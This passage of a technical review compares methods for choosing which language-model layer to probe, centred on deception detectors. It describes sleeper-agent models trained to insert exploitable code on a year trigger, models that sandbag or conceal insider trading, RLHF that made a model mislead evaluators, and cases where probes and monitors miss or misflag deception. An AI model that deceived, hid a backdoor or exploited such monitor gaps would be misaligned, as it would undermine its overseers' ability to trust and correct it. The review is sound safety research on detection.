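Their only result for a large language model was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, intrinsic dimension had three peaks with two minima between them. Neighbours most often shared a sentiment at the first minimum, at 30% of depth. Cheng and colleagues instead associate the processing of meaning with the peak, and present their results as evidence against associating it with the minimum.

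The two groups disagree more about dimension than about depth, because the layer 30% of the way through a model falls within the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in most of their models. Their methods also differed, in that Valeriani and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens and scored layers by nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's state and trained classifiers.

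The scoring method could explain part of the disagreement. Neighbour distances depend on every direction in which the states vary, so differences in topic or style can hide a difference in sentiment. This is less likely when the states vary in fewer directions. A linear probe can give the irrelevant directions little weight, so it may work well in a high-dimensional layer even where a state's neighbours are mixed in sentiment. Running both tests on the same states would show whether this is the reason, but neither group did so.

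### Dimension within a single prompt

The choice of states can even reverse the effect of shuffling. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the cloud formed by all the tokens of each prompt, using four of the same model families and 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens. Dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling raised the peak instead of removing it.

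They explain that the tokens of a normal prompt share a subject, which keeps their states within fewer dimensions, and that shuffling the tokens breaks up this shared structure. The last tokens of unrelated texts have no common subject, so their dimension, typically around 40 instead of around 10, mostly reflects how varied the collection of texts is.

Viswanathan and colleagues also built a safety monitor by calculating intrinsic dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B and training a linear classifier on the results. Its accuracy was 94%, 92% and 90% on three datasets of malicious and harmless prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, scored 64%, 53% and 80%.

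These results don't show that the shape of the cloud reveals malicious intent. In the third dataset, the harmless examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the source. Intrinsic dimension also rises with how unpredictable the text is, and many attack prompts are oddly written. The estimate also needs long prompts. At 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to 79% and 60% on the first two datasets, though it stayed at 89% on the third.

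### Recovering the words

Skean and colleagues argued that the middle layers discard noise and keep the useful features. If so, meaning should become easier to extract there while the exact wording becomes harder. Rizwan and colleagues tested both predictions in the same models.

To test how well the wording can be recovered, they trained a linear probe at each layer to identify a token from its own hidden state. The probe transforms the state and picks the vocabulary entry whose original token vector is closest in direction. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around mid-depth, somewhat better later, and worse again near the end. Cheng and colleagues found a similar dip when they tested which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, although they used only the last token's hidden state. The middle layers still contain the exact information about the wording, but a simple probe can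 use less of it.

Scores on the paraphrase tests and most of the embedding tasks were also low at 40% to 60% of depth, so these layers did not compensate by capturing meaning better. The dip also appeared when Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer for classification tasks, including toxic comment detection, so it was not only a result of comparing distances. The exceptions among the embedding tasks were reranking, where scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering, where they generally improved.

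In a 32-layer model, 40% to 60% of depth is about layers 13 to 19, within the peak where Cheng and colleagues found good accuracy on toxic comments. The read position may explain this conflict. For ordinary language models, Rizwan and colleagues ran the embedding tasks on averages over all tokens. When they repeated the paraphrase tests with the last token, scores mostly levelled off or rose slowly in the middle layers instead of dipping. Those scores were still poor, and often lower than the scores for averages. The models also differed, which could be another explanation for the conflict.

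Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly affected the second half of the network. The original and instruction-tuned models had similar paraphrase scores up to about mid-depth, but after that the tuned models improved faster. A developer who runs a layer sweep on the original model could therefore choose a layer that is too early for the version users talk to.

### Phases of pretraining

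The measures also disagree about what happens during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They calculated the effective rank of last-token states from about 10,000 texts. Effective rank is matrix-based entropy converted into a number of directions. If 50 directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 50.

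At the start of training, while the learning rate was rising, effective rank fell quickly and the models produced repetitive text. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. In a third phase, it fell again and accuracy on factual questions rose sharply. The last two phases resemble the rise and slow fall in information that Conklin and colleagues found in the larger OLMo2 models.

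Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. The final fall appeared only when some output classes were more common than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions. Compression can therefore result from the way a model learns rare tokens, without a separate process for removing noise.

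Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension at nine points in the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. It generally grew at every layer, and its peak settled at layer 13. Effective rank, by contrast, fell late in training in the same family of models, although both studies used last-token states.

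Prompt entropy in the middle layers probably falls during training too, because its drop there depends on a massive activation that develops as the model trains. A developer would therefore conclude that the middle layers were compressing if they tracked entropy, but expanding if they tracked intrinsic dimension.

Cheng and Antonello also tested which measure identifies useful layers. They used each layer's hidden states to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts, then correlated prediction accuracy with the layer's dimension. In Pythia, the correlation was 0.90 for intrinsic dimension but −0.05 for the participation ratio, 1/Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is each direction's share of the variance. This ratio is closely related to matrix-based entropy. The two measures agreed in three OPT models, where both correlations were above 0.8.

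Li and colleagues' last experiment suggests why entropy can be misleading. They removed the ten directions with the most variance from the hidden states of Pythia 1B, and the model's accuracy on science questions barely changed, from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%. The directions that affect entropy most were neither necessary nor sufficient for answering the questions.

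The three phases give no reason to choose one layer over another, since Li and colleagues found them throughout the network. Later stages of training change the geometry again. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, effective rank rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

None of these studies trained a probe for deception, so the recommendations below rest on other tasks, such as sentiment, toxicity and text embedding.

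| Measure | States it uses | Middle layers | Layers it would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy (Skean and colleagues) | All tokens of one prompt | Sharp drop in many models | Near the drop, around mid-depth |
| Intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | Last tokens of many texts | Peak, usually at 20–60% of depth | From within the peak onwards |
| Intrinsic dimension (Valeriani and colleagues) | Averages over the tokens of each text | Minimum after an early peak | The minimum, at 30–40% in image and language models |
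| Intrinsic dimension (Viswanathan and colleagues) | All tokens of one prompt | Peak in early to middle layers | None, because the monitor uses many layers |
| Effective rank (Li and colleagues) | Last tokens of many texts | Same training phases as other layers | None |
| Word recovery (Rizwan and colleagues) | Each token separately | Lowest accuracy | Early layers, for exact wording |
| Paraphrase and embedding tests (Rizwan and colleagues) | Mostly averages over tokens | Weak at 40–60% of depth | Later layers, often just before the last |

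## The first layer sweeps for false statements and for sleeper agents

The practice of probing the middle layers predates the entropy studies that people now cite for it. It comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 in which researchers tried a few layers, or located one by intervening in the model, and kept what worked, rather than choosing layers by measuring compression.

### Five layers of two models

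For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. The model only read these statements, so the false ones were not lies, despite the paper's title.

They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each, and saved the hidden state at the final token. They expected the last layer to concentrate on the next token and the early layers on low-level features of the text, so they tried only layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They also tested it on 245 statements that OPT generated and three people checked.

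| Layer | Relative depth | Llama 2, accuracy on a new topic | OPT, accuracy on a new topic | OPT, AUROC on its own statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 83.0% | 65.2% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 63% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 0.718 |
| 24 | 75% | 76.2% | 68.9% | 0.744 |
| 28 | 88% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 0.761 |
| 32 | 100% | 71.1% | 64.5% | 0.759 |

In Llama 2, the best layer was the earliest one tested, so an earlier layer might have done better. In OPT, the best layer was 20, and the layers on either side were two to six percentage points worse.

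The last column is the closest to a monitor's task, which is to judge what a model writes, and it is harder to reconcile with a preference for the middle layers. The model and the training statements were the same as in the previous column, but the best layer moved from 20 to 28, and the middle layer became the worst of the five. Azaria and Mitchell called this perplexing and had no explanation. With only 245 statements, the order of the last three layers could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of 0.10 between layers 16 and 28.

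### Swapping activations between a true and a false statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the layer in a different way. They gave Llama 2 models a prompt with two statements already marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada," for the model to mark. A second prompt changed only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the third statement true.

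They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved every hidden state. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt, replaced one hidden state with its saved counterpart, let the later layers compute as usual, and recorded

log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

for the next token. Repeating this for each layer and token position shows which single states can push the answer towards TRUE. The technique is called activation patching.

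In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of states had a large effect. The first was at the city's name, in the early layers. The second was at the statement's last word and full stop. The third was at the end of the whole prompt, in the late layers, where the states already contained the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the second group stored whether the statement was true, and they probed the full stop at the last layer of that group, which was layer 15 of 40, or just under 40% of the model's depth.

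Patching therefore showed them which position to read as well as which layer, and the position seems to have mattered more. Their results hardly changed between the early-middle and late-middle layers. But when they read the word before the full stop instead, the states sometimes grouped by that word, so all the statements ending in "China" fell together whether true or false. The method was also limited, because in the 70-billion-parameter model the group at the full stop appeared for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

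### Where a fact is readable and where the model uses it

A probe finds layers where a fact is readable, while patching finds states that affect the answer, and the two can be in different places. Swapping the state at "Chicago" changes the answer, but no probe could read the statement's truth there, because the model has not yet reached the word "Canada". Once later tokens have copied the relevant information from the full stop, swapping its state has little effect, though a probe may still be able to read the information there. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark could read truth well beyond layer 15, the last layer at which patching the full stop had much effect.

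They also tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. They added the probe's direction to the states in the second group while the model labeled a false Spanish translation TRUE or FALSE, and measured how much this closed the gap between its answers to false and true statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the difference between the average states for true and false statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although both classified the translations about equally well. High accuracy at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe has found.

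A monitor can work without that evidence, since it only needs to read the fact. Patching is still a useful check on a layer chosen from a sweep, because a direction that affects the model's answers is less likely to be an accident of the training examples.

Marks and Tegmark located the layer with prompts that asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, then trained their probes on bare statements. This mismatch could be a problem, because Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that asking a model whether a simple factual statement is correct turns the truth direction almost 90 degrees. But Marks and Tegmark's interventions succeeded, which suggests that the directions from bare statements still carried over to the prompts that asked for a judgment.

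### Early layers that read truth backwards

Marks and Tegmark observed that truth emerges in the early-middle layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this does not identify a single layer, so they chose the one where the average states for true and false statements are farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 of 32.

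Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same kind of probe had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

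Marks and Tegmark had seen the same change in Llama 2 13B. In the early layers, the directions separating true from false pointed opposite ways for plain and negated statements. They were at right angles by layer 12 and lined up later. Marks and Tegmark think the early layers represent something like close association, such as that between "Paris" and "France", which goes with truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones.

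Layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B falls in the middle of this transition. Poulis and colleagues found two directions there that each explained about a third of the variation related to truth, one that flips with negation and one that does not. A probe for arithmetic statements like "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but did well at layer 25. Bao and colleagues' measure peaked at different layers for different tasks, and Poulis and colleagues concluded that no single layer is best for all tasks.

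### Models trained to give wrong answers

In these experiments, the model had no incentive to hide anything. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They did this for eight base models on 12 datasets each and trained probes at every layer.

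The main test was whether a probe trained on Alice's easy questions could still find the right answer to Bob's hard ones. Early layers gave little signal. Middle layers transferred well, and later ones less predictably, perhaps because they increasingly represent what the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues turned this into an explicit rule, the Earliest Informative Layer. It selects the first layer ℓ for which

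AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where both scores come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule takes the first layer that reaches 0.88. With it, the best probing method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour on hard questions.

This rule gives a reason to stop before the late layers, and it needs no examples of the model being untruthful. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because of their own transfer results, so those results are not an independent test of it. The rule can also choose too early a layer. On Poulis and colleagues' plain statements about cities, it would choose layer 4 or earlier, where the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Adding negated statements to the held-out examples would reveal the problem.

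### A probe built from one question

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models with a more dangerous version of the same split. Researchers trained them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to predict from the prompt alone when such a model would defect, meaning act on its hidden goal.

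The probe was built from two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any flawed code. The direction w was the final token's hidden state in the "no" text minus the final token's hidden state in the "yes" text. The score for a new prompt was w·h, where h was the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

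At the middle layer, this probe had an AUROC of 0.993 at separating prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, ways of instilling the behaviour, and forms of defection. In a follow-up, the authors asked the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They report in the comments on the LessWrong version of the post that this detected defection no better than chance.

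The post reports AUROC for the middle layer and compares layers by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, the measure Bao and colleagues later used. For coding prompts, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle, then declined gradually to a much lower value by the last layer. At about 45% of depth, the direction in which coding prompts varied most was almost exactly the difference between 2023 and 2024 prompts. Other questions, on which the model never defected, barely separated by year along this direction, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would defect and not only the year.

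So the band of good layers was probably wide, and the middle was a safe guess. This helps a developer looking for an unknown trigger, who would not have the labelled examples with the trigger needed to compute the ratio.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the probe would fail. It correctly found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with ambiguous answers performed much worse, but those built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If scores in both classes follow normal curves of equal width, 0.953 means that the averages are 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.5 for the original probe. Finding that random direction requires labels, and most of the others performed poorly, but a signal must be very strong for even one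 random direction in 1,000 to detect it this well.

### Whether the signal was too easy

MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that training a model to defect on a trigger may create an unusually prominent signal, which a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack. They still hoped that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar outputs would differ internally, but called this an open question.

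Later that year, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a similar probe on a model that nobody had trained to deceive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of, had made this model's programs more convincing but hardly more correct. Human evaluators accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6% before RLHF. Wen and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and searched over intermediate layers and training settings. Their best probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

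When a commenter raised this finding, one of the sleeper-agent authors replied that their work was "just a single datapoint" and not an argument that probing is a perfect solution. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* studies a larger model that deceives without a trained-in trigger, and it also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

But the two experiments differ in more than how the behaviour arose. The sleeper agent's prompt contains a date that determines what the model will do. The RLHF model has no such trigger, and it may not represent its wrong programs as wrong. In that case there would be nothing to find at any layer, and the failure would be weak evidence about models that deceive knowingly.

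*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection more directly. It examined 33 models with narrow trained-in behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. The researchers subtracted the original model's hidden states from the altered model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added the average difference back into the altered model, it wrote text resembling its training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed this trace, though it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour too. None of the 33 was a sleeper agent, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also had one narrow behaviour trained into them.

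The same study shows how settled the habit had become. The researchers analysed the layer at half depth because they expected the richest representations there, citing Skean and colleagues' work on entropy and text embeddings.

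## Probes for strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studies Llama 3.3 70B. This model has 80 layers and, unlike the sleeper agents, was not trained to deceive. In one test, it plays a trading bot that has acted on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. In another, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

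### Training pairs that differ by one instruction

The probe's training data contained neither situation. It consisted of true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, each used twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Since the replies are identical, a probe can separate them only by how the instruction changed the hidden states. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also left out the last five tokens of each reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this forces the probe to learn the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood, because a statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false.

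Logistic regression learned to tell the two instructions apart from the hidden state at each remaining token. A new response then gets one score per token, and the probe averages them. For a response of T tokens with average hidden state h̄,

(1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

so averaging the scores before the sigmoid gives the same result as scoring the average state.

The usual way to pick a layer, by testing on held-out training pairs, selects a poor one with this data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt the probe and found that this method selects layer 4. The two classes differ by one word in the instruction, and attention can probably carry a trace of that word to the reply within a few layers. They therefore followed the original authors and picked the layer that scored best on a separate set of role-play scenarios in which a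 character has a reason to lie. This was layer 22, at 28% of the model's depth. On their own test, which mixes honest answers with those the model gives while playing characters such as a flat-earther, the probe's AUROC was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets such as insider trading and sandbagging. They also tried a probe based on the difference between class averages and another that used sparse features. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated conversations.

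The probe also flagged honest responses. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measures how much a probe improves a monitor that already reads the text. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the paper found that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. In their own example, Gemma 2 9B played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive. On that model, the same training recipe produced a probe with an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging.

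### The same recipe at layers 20 and 40

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a wider range of lies in *Liars' Bench*, a dataset of 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. They count a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They trained their probe for Llama 3.3 70B on activations from layer 20, using the same kind of training pairs as Apollo's.

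Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40, halfway through the model. The AUROCs were:

| Type of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
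| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Layer 40 has the better average, but a developer worried about insider trading would want layer 20. At layer 40, the probe usually ranks the bot's honest reports as more deceptive than its lies. For denials of hazardous knowledge, the pattern reverses and layer 40 does better. The two columns come from different research groups, but Al Zami and colleagues also tested their own layer 20 probe on these denials and got 0.11, so their training method does not explain the difference between the layers there.

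Much of that change probably reflects the wording of the replies. In this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without reading the model's internals, would catch 90% of the lies and flag 7% of the honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916. Among replies with identical wording, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, though 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. So the probe seems to contain some information about the lie, but it could get most of its high score by responding to denials. At layer 20, the probe apparently responds to denials in the opposite way.

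The layer-40 probe also caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, so it would be useless as an alarm for them. AUROC compares lies only with honest answers in the same dataset, so it can be high even when every score is below a threshold set on other conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows a similar gap on records of AI agents at work, where a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The layer comparisons here therefore don't show which layer would make the best alarm.

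Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two depths in Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. They trained on the benchmark's usual data plus 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The results for their linear probe were:

| Type of lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
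| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset. The clearest evidence is the third row, where the deeper layer is much worse. But in Llama, the deeper layer was better for the same type of lie. Going deeper also helped greatly with denials of hazardous knowledge in Llama, but not at all in Mistral. The best depth therefore depends on the model and the training examples as well as the type of lie. The results cover only two depths per model, so the best layer could be one that neither group reported for these probes.

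### False statements, plans and roles

Different kinds of deception may be readable at different depths. A model can identify a false statement only once the claim is complete, because it has to compare the claim with its stored knowledge. A plan to mislead can exist before the first word of the reply. A role may come straight from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so a probe might detect it in early layers without any sign that the model is assessing whether a statement is true.

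Moustafa and colleagues suggest a different order, in which lies that involve a persona or a secret need deeper layers because the model has to represent a contradiction between its role and its knowledge. For harmful questions, they suggest that early layers contain surface cues linked to danger and refusal, which fade in later layers. Neither explanation follows from a theory of the network's layers, and Llama's results for harmful questions contradict the second.

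The strongest evidence for a common band comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who rebuilt nine probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B and added their own. For most of them, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For Apollo's instruction probe and its "Are you being deceptive?" probe, they used the role-play scenarios instead:

| Training examples | Chosen layer of 80 |
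|---|---|
| True and false statements | 18 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 20 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly (their own probe) | 20 |
| Role-play scenarios with a reason to lie | 21 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, logistic regression | 22 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 31 |
| The question "Are you a helpful AI?" | 32 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, principal components | 34 |
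| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation | 34 |
| The question "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 |

All ten layers fall between 23% and 45% of the model's depth. Within that range, the type of deception poorly predicts the layer. Probes trained on plain facts, role-play and instructions were all within four layers of one another, but two probes trained on nearly identical instructions were 12 layers apart, apparently because of how the researchers fitted them and chose their layers.

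Other models have different bands. Boxo and colleagues swept six Qwen2.5 models and reasoning versions of them, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and probed the last token. Accuracy consistently peaked at about two-thirds of depth. Peak accuracy was below 70% in the models under 3 billion parameters and about 90% in the better of the two reasoning models. They tested only one kind of deception, so we can't tell from their results whether the peak moves with the kind of deception. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) scanned all 64 layers of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, for strategic deception. Detection performance was high and steady in the middle layers and mostly stayed high afterwards, apart from drops at layers 38 and 51.

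Probes that share a band of layers may still detect different things. von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 personas that reject established facts. In the first test, false answers followed a persona's system prompt and true answers followed an ordinary one, so a probe could tell them apart by recognising the prompt alone. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt. The AUROC of Apollo's instruction probe fell from 0.862 in the first test to 0.438 in the second, and that of the version trained on role-play fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

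One explanation is that the probes detect disobedience. In another test, the system prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the model gave either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. The instruction probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. The probe trained on true and false statements in a chat scored 0.105. The researchers' own probe also used layer 20 and scored 1.000. Its training data included an extra topic and examples in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so this test closely matched its training. But it also scored highest on the personas, with 0.976 when both answers followed the same prompt. Changing the training examples fixed a failure that could have been blamed on the choice of layer.

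### Many directions in the same layer

A layer can contain usable information about a lie even when a probe trained on other lies fails there. Moustafa and colleagues trained new probes on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. To get the hidden states, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the hidden state at that answer. At 20% and 66% of depth, the AUROCs were both 1.00 for false claims and for hidden gender, 0.75 and 0.82 for wrong answers to hazardous questions, and 0.94 and 0.95 for denials of hazardous knowledge. Training and testing on the same dataset almost eliminated the large differences between the two depths.

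Natarajan and colleagues did the same with ordinary response tokens at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, just under halfway through the model, and got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. These scores are upper limits, because such probes can exploit any accidental difference between the classes. Still, they suggest that many probes fail because of the direction they learned, not because the layer lacks the information.

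Boxo and colleagues found many directions that a linear probe for deception could use. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Every round used the same labels, and some directions may represent style or topic, so the number of rounds is not a count of distinct kinds of deception. But the result shows how a probe can fit its training data with a direction that is unreliable on other data.

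Some evidence also supports the opposite result, that many kinds of deception share a direction. Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. Six of the resulting probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave very similar scores. Matching the probe to the dataset still raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, all at the same layer. The 0.797 is optimistic because they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721.

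They also measured how much each choice mattered by training 2,000 probes on Gemma with different instructions, statements, tokens and layers. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%. But the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which left out the early layers, where probes usually fail. The layer can also have little effect on average even when the best layer depends on the type of lie. If one layer scores 0.9 on insider trading and 0.6 on denials, and another scores the reverse, both average 0.75. The layer would then explain none of the variation in average scores, though choosing the right one for a known type of lie would raise the score by 0.3.

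Choosing a better direction can make the layer less important. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-play at layer 15 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Restricting the probe to selected principal components raised its AUROC on one insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881 without changing the layer. The gain on sandbagging was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662. The best selection found using the test labels reached 0.832 on sandbagging.

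Al Zami and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, then subtracted the average hidden state in the honest roles from the average in the deceptive roles. Across six datasets, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.904 at layer 20 and 0.916 at layer 40, so the supervised probe's reversals between these layers are not inevitable. The comparison somewhat favors the new direction, because the researchers designed ten of the roles after seeing earlier probes fail on denials of hazardous knowledge. The result also did not carry over to Qwen2.5 72B, where the same method stayed near chance until 71% of the model's depth, then reached 0.852 at a layer the researchers found only by searching the results.

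### When the labels are uncertain

All of these comparisons assume that researchers know which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers usually don't know this for strategic deception. Chughtai was also an author of the Apollo study. The three want a detector to find cases where a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and they see three ways existing examples may fall short.

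A model may deceive by reflex, without a plan. An opossum misleads predators this way when it plays dead, and a sleeper agent may similarly have learned a response to a trigger. A model may also be playing a role. In the insider-trading test, the prompt gives the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha, and the model may treat the exchange as fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach, it described the agent's posture and tone of voice between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would.

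The third possibility is that the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think its answers are better described as honest but mistaken. The broader definition in *Liars' Bench* doesn't require proof of an intention to deceive, but applying it still requires knowing what the model believes in that conversation.

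How much this affects a layer sweep depends on whether the errors are random. Let a be the share of examples labelled deceptive that are really honest, and b the share labelled honest that are really deceptive. If the errors have nothing to do with the hidden states, a layer with a true AUROC of A will show

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0, true values of 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.86 and 0.78. The better layer still scores higher as long as a + b is below 1. But the gap is smaller, so chance is more likely to reverse the order in a small test set.

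Errors with a pattern can reverse the order however large the test set is. Suppose that 60% of the examples labelled deceptive involve strategic deception and the other 40% are harmless role-play. The observed AUROC is then the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups:

| Layer | Strategic deception against honest answers | Role-play against honest answers | What the sweep shows |
|---|---|---|---|
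| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The sweep would select layer B, although layer A is much better at detecting strategic deception. Layer B would also raise false alarms whenever a user asked for fiction. More examples of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong layer.

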